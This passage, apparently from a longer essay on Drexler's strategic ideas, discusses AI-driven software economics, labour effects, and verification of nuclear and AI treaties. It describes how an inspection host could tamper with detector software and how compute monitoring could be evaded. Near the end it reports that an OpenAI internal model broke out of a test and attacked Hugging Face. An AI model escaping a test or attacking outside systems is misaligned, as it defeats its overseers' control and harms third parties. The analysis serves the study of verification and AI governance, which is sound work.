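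Cheaper models may limit how much sellers of more capable ones can charge. The Rundown AI reports in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026) that Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 per cent, but Ergo cost a tenth as much. If that means a tenth of the cost per attempt, each task Ergo completes costs about 13 per cent as much (0.1 × 85/65), excluding the cost of finding and redoing the failures. The saving is worthwhile for a simple tool whose mistakes are obvious, but for a program that calculates drug doses, finding the failures could easily cost more than Ergo saves.

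So far, more people have started writing programs, while revenue has become more concentrated. The evidence probably understates how widely programming has spread, because a list app that a ward sister makes for one ward never appears in an app store, a public registry or sales figures. Its only visible effect might be that the hospital doesn't renew a subscription.

### The fall in software shares

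The S&P 500 index of software and services companies fell by more than 26 per cent between late January and April 2026, as investors feared that customers would cancel subscriptions and use AI to build their own programs more cheaply. Traders called the fall the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service (SaaS), which customers rent over the internet. By 6 October the index was up 5 per cent for the year, as Jose (2026) reports in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*. Analysts had raised their forecast for the sector's 2026 earnings growth from 13.8 per cent in March to 20.6 per cent.

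Customers' behaviour changed much less than share prices did. Paul Wick, an investment manager, told S&P Global during the sell-off that there was no real sign of corporations replacing their large suppliers with AI-written programs. Share price and customer behaviour diverged widely at Atlassian, which makes tools for managing software projects. According to SaaStr's *Beyond the SaaSpocalypse* (2026), its shares were down about 57 per cent at their low in March, then gained 88 per cent in August alone. Revenue for the quarter it reported that month was 28 per cent higher than a year before.

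Salesforce's results were less impressive. MarketWatch reports revenue growth of 10.8 per cent in the quarter before October's, but SaaStr calculates that growth was only 6.4 per cent excluding a company Salesforce had bought. Slow growth is weak evidence that customers are building their own programs, because the industry began slowing before anyone had a capable coding agent. S&P Global points out that SaaS companies never recovered the 30 per cent growth rates of 2021.

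The recovery was also uneven. During the sell-off, the investor's blog post *2016 vs 2026 saas crash* (2026) found that large companies' shares were holding up while small companies' were collapsing. In the spring, SaaStr's *The SaaSpocalypse Is Officially Over* (2026) noted that suppliers of infrastructure, such as databases and cloud services, had lifted the average while the median software company was still far down. By October, shares in chipmakers were up 87.5 per cent for the year, and several security companies had more than doubled. Investors were betting on companies that sold what was scarce. They may be wrong, as they seem to have been in April, and by late November they were worrying about how AI companies would pay for their data centres.

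None of this shows that suppliers are safe, because large customers often sign contracts for several years. A hospital that decided in March to build its own program might still be paying its old supplier in 2028. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told Jose that the real test could come in the second half of 2027, when more data-centre capacity might make AI coding a bigger threat.

### When cheaper programs mean more programmers

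In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper steam power had many new uses. Programming could follow the same pattern. Suppose AI lets one programmer do the work of five. If customers want five times as many programs, the number of programmers stays the same. If they want ten times as many, it doubles, and if they want only twice as many, it falls by 60 per cent.

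The elasticity of demand, *e*, measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If each program takes 1/*k* as much labour as before, and its price falls in proportion, customers buy *k*ᵉ times as many programs, and employment becomes *k*ᵉ⁻¹ times its old level. Employment therefore rises only if *e* is above 1. With *k* = 5, for example, an elasticity of 1.5 multiplies employment by 2.2, and an elasticity of 0.5 cuts it by 55 per cent.

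The elasticity varies by type of software. A hospital needs one payroll system and won't buy a second even if the price halves. But its departments may have hundreds of small requests that were never worth a programmer's time, such as a form that warns the pharmacy when a patient's kidney function drops. The App Store figures suggest that people already have nearly all the phone apps they want. Demand can even fall for a while if customers expect prices to keep dropping, since a clinic may wait a year to get the same program for half the price.

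Prices may also fall less than coding costs, because testing, approval and support still take people's time. Extra demand for software creates work for other workers as well as programmers, since someone has to install and explain the new programs.

#### Young workers in the United States

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed group of firms. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how many of their tasks AI could help with or do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the group most exposed to AI. They found no sign of widespread job losses from AI.

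Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as it did in the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and base pay changed little. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising in jobs where people use it to help with their own work. The researchers suggest that AI substitutes better for written knowledge, which is mainly what new graduates have, than for what people learn on the job.

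Cheap software can explain only part of this gap, because the gap remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded. It is also unclear how much of the gap AI of any kind explains. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the same researchers say that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's data. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, which counts against expensive borrowing as the cause. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, says that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain.

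Statistics Canada, by contrast, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and the hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). If young Canadians are struggling in every kind of job, a weak labour market is a simpler explanation than AI. It explains the American figures less easily, since the same age group gained jobs in the less exposed occupations there.

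#### Fewer computer science students

Students have already reacted by turning away from computing. In autumn 2026, undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science at American universities fell by more than 12 per cent, while total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. Over two years, the field lost 18 per cent of its undergraduates and 27 per cent of its graduate students. *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, October 2026) reports these figures from the National Student Clearinghouse.

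Enrolment measures what students expect, not how many programmers firms will need. Someone who starts a four-year degree in 2026 will look for work in 2030, when agents may do far more or customers may want far more programs. If demand for software is elastic, firms could face a shortage of experienced people, made worse by having hired few beginners in the 2020s.

### What stays scarce

The direct gain in a country's total output from cheaper software development is limited by how much labour and equipment that development uses. Suppose it uses 3 per cent of the country's total, and AI makes it possible to do the same work with a fifth as much. That would free 2.4 per cent for other uses, for a one-time rise in output of roughly 2.4 per cent. Any larger gain has to come from what the new programs do for the rest of the economy.

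Amdahl's law limits the gains there, as it limits delivery speed. If poor planning leaves a hospital's operating theatres idle for 10 per cent of the day, a perfect booking program would allow at most 11 per cent more operations (1/0.9 = 1.11). To do more than that, the hospital would need more surgeons, nurses and beds.

The economist Eli Dourado argues in *Heretical Thoughts on AI* that computers, the internet and mobile phones did not remove the main obstacles in housing, energy, transport or health. He thinks this is why the wider economy stagnated despite impressive progress in computing. The cost of clinical trials, for example, has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, and Dourado blames most of the increase on dysfunction in the industry. If better software saved $5,000 per patient on record-keeping, the trial would cost 1 per cent less.

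Drexler argues in *The Bypass Principle* that people notice obstacles much more easily than ways round them. A company's resistance to change may not stop AI adoption, because its customers can switch to a competitor organised around AI. He expects this to work best where a firm can change its internal processes without changing how it deals with outsiders. In a supply chain, for example, a buyer cares about parts, prices and delivery dates, and doesn't need to know how the supplier works internally. If dealings between firms are too rigid for a newcomer to fit in, one company can take over both sides and automate them together.

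Drexler applies the same reasoning to regulation. AI could fill in the forms and design products to meet the rules from the start, which would avoid later corrections. It could also help a company find a country whose rules allow what its own country forbids. A drug company might run cheaper trials that way, but some of the rules it escapes exist to protect patients. Drexler acknowledges the general danger, writing that "obstacles to achievement have also blocked folly".

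The argument is strongest where customers can easily change supplier and a product's quality is easy to check. A car maker can replace a slow bracket supplier within months. A town with one hospital can't switch to a better-organised competitor, and a new hospital would need land, planning permission and staff before its software made any difference. AI might still ease the shortage of operating theatres by helping to find drugs that make some operations unnecessary. Those drugs would need trials, and a trial that compares five-year survival takes at least five years, unless regulators accept an earlier sign that the drug works.

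## What fast, secure software would change between states

The other half of Drexler's fifth premise is that plentiful, secure software gives states options they now dismiss. Suppose a defence ministry considers using 10,000 linked sensors and interceptors from 30 suppliers to protect a border from drones. Its planners expect the software to take six years and the factories another four. They also expect the network to contain flaws that an enemy could use to switch it off, so they drop the idea and buy more missiles, which they know how to build.

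If AI sped up the software work tenfold, the project would take 4.6 years instead of ten, including four for the factories. Proofs might keep the network working in a war. *Breaking Software Bottlenecks* argues that planners who assume future software will be as slow and faulty as today's never seriously study such options, including ones that could ease conflict between rivals. Budget habits have the same effect. Deutch and Fedor (2026), writing for the Hoover Institution, describe how the United States adjusted its Cold War defences through annual reviews that moved money between established categories. A system that fits no category does badly in such a review.

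### From secure software to mass defence

Drexler expects the strategic effects of AI to arrive in a particular order, because each step depends on earlier ones. Drexler's *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025) gives the order in a footnote:

1. AI rapidly produces provably secure software, since it is already improving quickly at coding and proving.
2. Trustworthy software makes structured transparency possible, which means arrangements that reveal agreed information to a party while keeping the rest hidden.
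3. Productive capacity grows enormously. This takes longer because factories are harder to develop than programs.
4. States can design, deploy and adapt new physical systems quickly and in large numbers.
5. States deploy overwhelming numbers of weapons that inspectors can confirm are defensive.

Drexler thinks fast progress could shorten the whole sequence without changing the order. The proofs that AI has written about real software are good evidence for the beginning of the sequence, but almost no evidence about the factories and weapons at the end.

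The number of interceptors matters a great deal in this plan. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 drones and each interceptor has a 30 per cent chance of hitting its target, independently of the others. With three interceptors for each drone, about 343 drones get through (1,000 × 0.7³). With ten, about 28 do. Mediocre interceptors can therefore succeed if there are enough of them, but the attacker could respond by building ten times as many drones, so Drexler combines mass deployment with verification that neither side is building new offensive forces.

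*AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (Drexler, 2024) proposes a late pivot, in which states keep competing under their present policies while analysts prepare plans for a turn to defence. Experts from rival states would first hold unofficial talks. Governments would then reconsider their policies as they became less certain who would win, and AI would help them change their forces within years, or possibly months. Arms manufacturers would keep their business because they would build the defensive systems.

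### The security dilemma in numbers

In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma's severity depends on whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, and on which kind has the advantage. Drexler hopes to improve both conditions. A reader's comment on *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* paraphrases him as saying that defensive build-ups have usually been hard to tell from offensive ones, and that better verification could help states distinguish them.

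*Coercive Cooperation* (Drexler, 2025) illustrates the choice with invented payoffs. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B cooperates | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| A seeks domination | 100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

The question marks stand for a race that either side might win or lose. Drexler says that informed, rational states with confidence in each other would cooperate. Cooperation depends heavily on that confidence. If the race is worth zero on average, each state does better by seeking domination whatever the other does. It gets 100 instead of 95 if the other cooperates, and 0 instead of −100 if the other seeks domination. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two rational players end up with a result that is worse for both than cooperation.

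Verification can remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability *q*, after which both states go back to racing. Cheating is then worth 100(1 − *q*), which is less than the 95 from complying if *q* exceeds 5 per cent, so on these figures even a poor inspection system would be enough to deter it.

That encouraging result depends on the small gap between 95 and 100, which Drexler justifies by the prospect of enormous growth. If the world economy grew a thousandfold and each side kept its half, each side's wealth would double about ten times. Taking 90 per cent instead of half would add less than one doubling. But Drexler concedes that these figures cover only material welfare and may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or of recovering lost territory. If a government valued domination at 200, inspectors would have to catch cheating more than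 52.5 per cent of the time.

### Inspecting a warhead without learning its design

Structured transparency has precedents. Drexler (2024) points out in *Security without Dystopia* that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to allow surveillance flights with restricted cameras, permit a limited number of site inspections, and leave missile silos visible to satellites. Each side revealed useful information and kept the rest secret.

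*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) divides the task into five parts and illustrates them with a letter. The envelope keeps outsiders from reading the letter (input privacy), and the writer leaves out sensitive details (output privacy). A signature shows who wrote it (input verification), and a wax seal shows that nobody has altered it (output verification). Flow governance is control over who may open or change the arrangement, like a safe whose combination only the recipient knows.

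Suppose two states agree to dismantle 100 nuclear warheads each. The host brings out an object, and a detector measures its radiation. Since the full measurement would reveal secrets of the design, a program compares it with a measurement of a genuine warhead and flags the object only if the two don't match. The host worries that the program will leak the design to the inspector, who worries that it will approve a fake while the real warhead stays in a bunker.

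Mathematicians could state the two main requirements exactly:

- **Secrecy:** any two measurements that receive the same verdict produce exactly the same output. The inspector then learns at most one bit per object, or 100 bits in all.
- **Accuracy:** the program approves an object only if its measurement lies within an agreed distance of the genuine one.

These theorems settle only part of what the states need to know.

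| What each state must check | How it can check | What a software proof settles |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Its experts read the code and the specification | That the code meets the specification, but not that the specification is the right one |
| Proof | It runs a proof checker of its own | The whole question, if the checker is sound |
| Compiled program | It checks a proof about the machine instructions | That this file is correct, but not that the device is running it |
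| Hardware | It takes sample devices apart | Nothing |
| Data fed in | It guards the object and chooses the genuine warhead for comparison | Nothing |

#### What the proof contributes

Proofs are especially useful between enemies because neither side has to trust the other's programmers. The host's own AI could write the inspection program, and the inspector could accept it after checking the proof with software that its own engineers built. In 2017 *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* warned that showing an inspection system to be free of hidden functions was "exceedingly difficult, and may never be satisfactorily proven". AI has made that judgment look too pessimistic for the system's software.

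A proof about the machine instructions also guards against a compiler that secretly adds a back door. The states would still have to agree on the specification. If the distance they agree to allow is too large, the program will approve a good fake even though it meets the specification.

#### Whether the device runs the agreed program

Some processors can produce a signed report of the program they have loaded. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes three checks on such a report. The signature must trace back to the processor's manufacturer, the fingerprint of the loaded code must match the agreed program, and the report must contain a new random number so that nobody can reuse an old report.

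This moves the trust to the manufacturer. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), which applies the method to audits of AI, notes that users have to trust Intel or AMD because the lowest layers of their systems are closed to outsiders. Two businesses might accept that, but a Chinese inspector verifying a nuclear treaty is unlikely to trust an American chipmaker. The device would also be in the host's building, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says that the physical security of today's devices is not designed to withstand an untrusted operator.

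*Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows how a host country might cheat during a nuclear inspection. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it to the host 30 days ahead. The researchers built a radiation detector and attacked it as a host could. They replaced functions in a library that the analysis code uses but left the analysis code alone, so a fingerprint of that code would still match. Between two and three o'clock on the Friday of the inspection, the replacement functions duplicated a tenth of the gamma rays that the detector recorded. A host could therefore remove a tenth of the nuclear material from each warhead, and after ten warheads it would have hidden as much as one contains.

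The researchers caught this attack with a version of fuzzing. Before handing over the detector, they took 100 measurements with random settings, including random clock times, and afterwards they repeated the same 100. On an untouched detector, none of the pairs of measurements differed by more than the alarm threshold, but on the tampered one 38 did. Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that their test, which used caesium, would miss a program that cheats only when it detects uranium or plutonium.

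#### Hardware and data

The chip itself could contain a hidden circuit. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, explain that inspection electronics may include chips with millions of parts about 50 nanometres across, far too small to see with X-ray imaging. They instead built a counter that uses no software. It has about 500 ordinary electronic parts, each large enough to X-ray or cut open, and only 15 of them handle the raw signal. In tests, it distinguished highly enriched uranium, standing in for a real warhead, from depleted uranium, standing in for a fake.

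A state can trust this device because it contains no programs, which is awkward for Drexler. But the approach suits a simple count of neutrons, and nobody could read a data centre's records with 500 transistors and resistors. Kowitt and colleagues also leave open how the two states would certify the parts, any of which someone could swap during shipping.

Choosing devices at random can partly make up for this weakness. Suppose the inspector supplies ten identical devices and the host tampers with one while it has them. The two states draw one at random for the inspection, and specialists take the other nine apart. If dismantling reveals any tampering, the host has a nine-in-ten chance of being caught. Drexler argues that confidence in supply chains "can be bootstrapped from an imperfect base", and random checks are one way to start.

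Even a perfect program running on a chip that no one has tampered with can only check the data it receives. The inspector needs a genuine warhead for comparison, and could take one from a randomly chosen deployed missile, since a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. An inspection program also can't check a warhead that the host never declares.

There is also no current treaty that needs such a program. New START expired in February 2026, and agreements between the two countries had focused on dismantling missiles and bombers rather than warheads.

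### Agreements about AI

Researchers have begun to apply the same ideas to possible treaties on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a state uses its AI chips. One uses security features in the chips. Two use separate devices, which tap network cables or measure, for example, electricity use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies.

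Baker and colleagues think the methods that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but expect cheats to get round the technical ones until engineers solve many open problems. For the software, they recommend formal verification of small, carefully chosen parts, and note that this would need better provers, which AI has since supplied. Hardware is still harder to verify, because the chip's designer, its manufacturer and the data centre's owner might all be working for the state under inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks.

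Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, try to avoid the hardware problem. Their design, which they have specified but not yet built, would work like this:

1. A device on the cables between a data centre and the outside world computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of everything that passes.
2. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the host keeps the full data.
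3. A simple optical splitter gives the host a copy of every signal sent to the inspector, so the host can confirm that nothing else leaks out.
4. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the host has to submit the matching data to a closed facility that checks them.

If the host has falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰). Neither state has to trust a processor that the other supplied. But people must still watch the building for hidden cables and radios, and the system cannot detect a secret data centre elsewhere.

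*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection by humans as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. *Total research transparency would be nice* discusses another option, called Plan A, in which states agree to "let each other see all the AI research". Plan A would need much less trusted machinery than Drexler's approach, but each state would have to give its rivals the secrets that structured transparency is meant to protect.

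Detecting a violation doesn't stop it, so states also need a reason to comply. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement in which tamper-resistant devices on AI chips only report whether states are complying. States would comply because their rivals would otherwise retaliate, perhaps by leaving the agreement themselves.

### The same capacity builds weapons and surveillance

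An AI that can write an inspection program can also write targeting software, and a system that finds secret missile factories could find dissidents. Drexler proposes building limits into the system to guard against surveillance. For example, a monitoring program might allow investigators 1,000 queries a year, too few to watch 50 million people. It might also require several independent bodies to approve a sensitive search.

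A proof that a program enforces the limit of 1,000 can't prevent a government from replacing that program with one whose limit is a billion. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs* therefore treats the power to change the arrangement as a separate problem. Requiring keys from both a court and a foreign government would help, as long as the hardware won't run any program without them.

Drexler's example shows how much power might be involved. In *Coercive Cooperation*, he offers as a truism that "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything", and imagines AI that monitors gene synthesis everywhere to stop someone making a pandemic virus. He admits that this suggests dystopian prospects, and replies only that advanced AI will be needed to govern such power. Whoever positions the AI could also thwart a political opponent. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* lists how such a world might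 go "badly off the rails" among the topics he mostly leaves aside. Baker and colleagues take the danger of centralised power more seriously, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

Faster software development would also make some limits on weapons harder to verify. Drexler expects states to build precisely constrained weapons, such as an interceptor that cannot reach the other side's cities. If a small fuel tank imposes that limit, a rival can measure the tank and rely on the limit for a while, because changing thousands of interceptors takes months. If software imposes the limit, the owner could remove it overnight, so rivals learn less from inspecting the current version. The states could require hardware that accepts only programs both have signed, but they would still have to inspect each other's chips.

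### Secure networks and attack tools

A state that secures its own networks might frighten its rivals if it keeps its tools for attacking theirs. Missile defence had this effect in the Cold War. Suppose two states have 1,000 missiles each, and one strikes first and destroys 900 of the other's. If the attacker's defence stops 95 per cent of the remaining 100, only five get through. Fifty would have got through if the other state had fired all 1,000. The defence therefore helps most when its owner attacks first, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such systems.

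Two states that can each shut down the other's power grid with a cyberattack may both hold back for fear of retaliation. If one replaces its grid's software with code proven correct, it can attack the other's grid without fearing the same in return.

Drexler proposes that both sides strengthen their defences together. Software suits this better than missile defence does. In the 1980s Ronald Reagan offered to share missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union, but Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him. If a state gave its rival proven grid software, the rival could check the proof instead of having to trust the state. Copying the program would cost nothing, and once both grids ran it, many of each side's attack tools would stop working.

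The main weakness of this answer is timing, because a government that controls its power companies could replace their software years before a rival with hundreds of privately owned ones. During those years it would have the equivalent of a missile shield. If it promised to delete its attack tools, no inspector could confirm that every copy was gone, because an exploit fits on a memory stick.

### Acting before a rival catches up

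In Drexler's order of events, secure software comes first and mass defence last, so for some time a leading state could have safe networks, strong attack tools and no defensive agreement. This interval is dangerous because the state might be tempted to use its lead before losing it.

Drexler warns that a state which believes it is losing, "rightly or wrongly", could see defeat as a threat to its existence. It might explode a nuclear weapon high above the ocean, which would wreck data centres hundreds of kilometres inland without directly killing anyone, and gamble that the victim would not respond with a deadlier attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) agree in *Superintelligence Strategy* that destabilising advances in AI could make war between great powers more likely.

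His main reason for hope is that nobody can be sure of winning. The Chinese operation Volt Typhoon had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before the Americans discovered it in 2023, so a state that feels secure may be mistaken. This should make a careful leader hesitate. The same uncertainty is less reassuring in a frightened rival, which may assume the worst if it can't tell how far behind it is.

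Drexler also suggests that one state could pressure another to cooperate for the benefit of both. He prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from the strategist Thomas Schelling. A threat is a promise to punish, while a warning describes what will follow anyway, such as a faster arms race if talks fail. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* (2026) goes further and proposes that states announce in advance which developments would make them intervene.

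Such announcements make reliable monitoring essential. If inspectors check 20 sites every month and each check has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, they will average two to three false alarms a year. Proven software would remove some causes of false alarms, but not others, such as faulty sensors and misunderstood reports.

This part of Drexler's argument is also the least developed. Cotton-Barratt asks for a realistic scenario of the strategic transformation. Drexler's sketch covers it in four short stages. In the decisive one, "Urgency overcomes institutional friction and bureaucratic routines", but he does not explain how. Nor does he name a particular defensive weapon in the sketch, estimate its cost or say how many a state would need. The LessWrong reader's request that Drexler substantiate his points is fair here too.

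### Who holds the strongest tools

Drexler's payoff table includes only two states, but private companies own the most capable AI. Leicht observes in *Locked Down* that governments have usually absorbed powerful technologies, from tanks to supercomputers, but that the leading AI systems are still outside their control. The companies don't fully control these systems either. Leicht reports that OpenAI's leading internal model broke out of a test without instruction and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. An army using such a model would gain speed but could not rely on it to stay within its orders.

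The American armed forces want more of this technology. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* reports that the House and Senate committee versions of the defence bill for 2026 both direct the Secretary of War to integrate commercial AI and set up teams to oversee and assess the models. According to CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, which argues for restraint, the National Security Strategy says that AI "will decide the future of military power".

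Private ownership of AI models complicates each step of Drexler's chain. A treaty between governments would have to bind companies that hold unreleased models, and a rival would have to guess how quickly a government could take over those models. Companies also decide who gets a head start, as Anthropic did when it first gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations.

States without a leading laboratory could safely use a foreign company's formally verified software, because they could check the proof themselves. But they would have no comparable way to check whether that company or its government was keeping a list of flaws in the software they already run.
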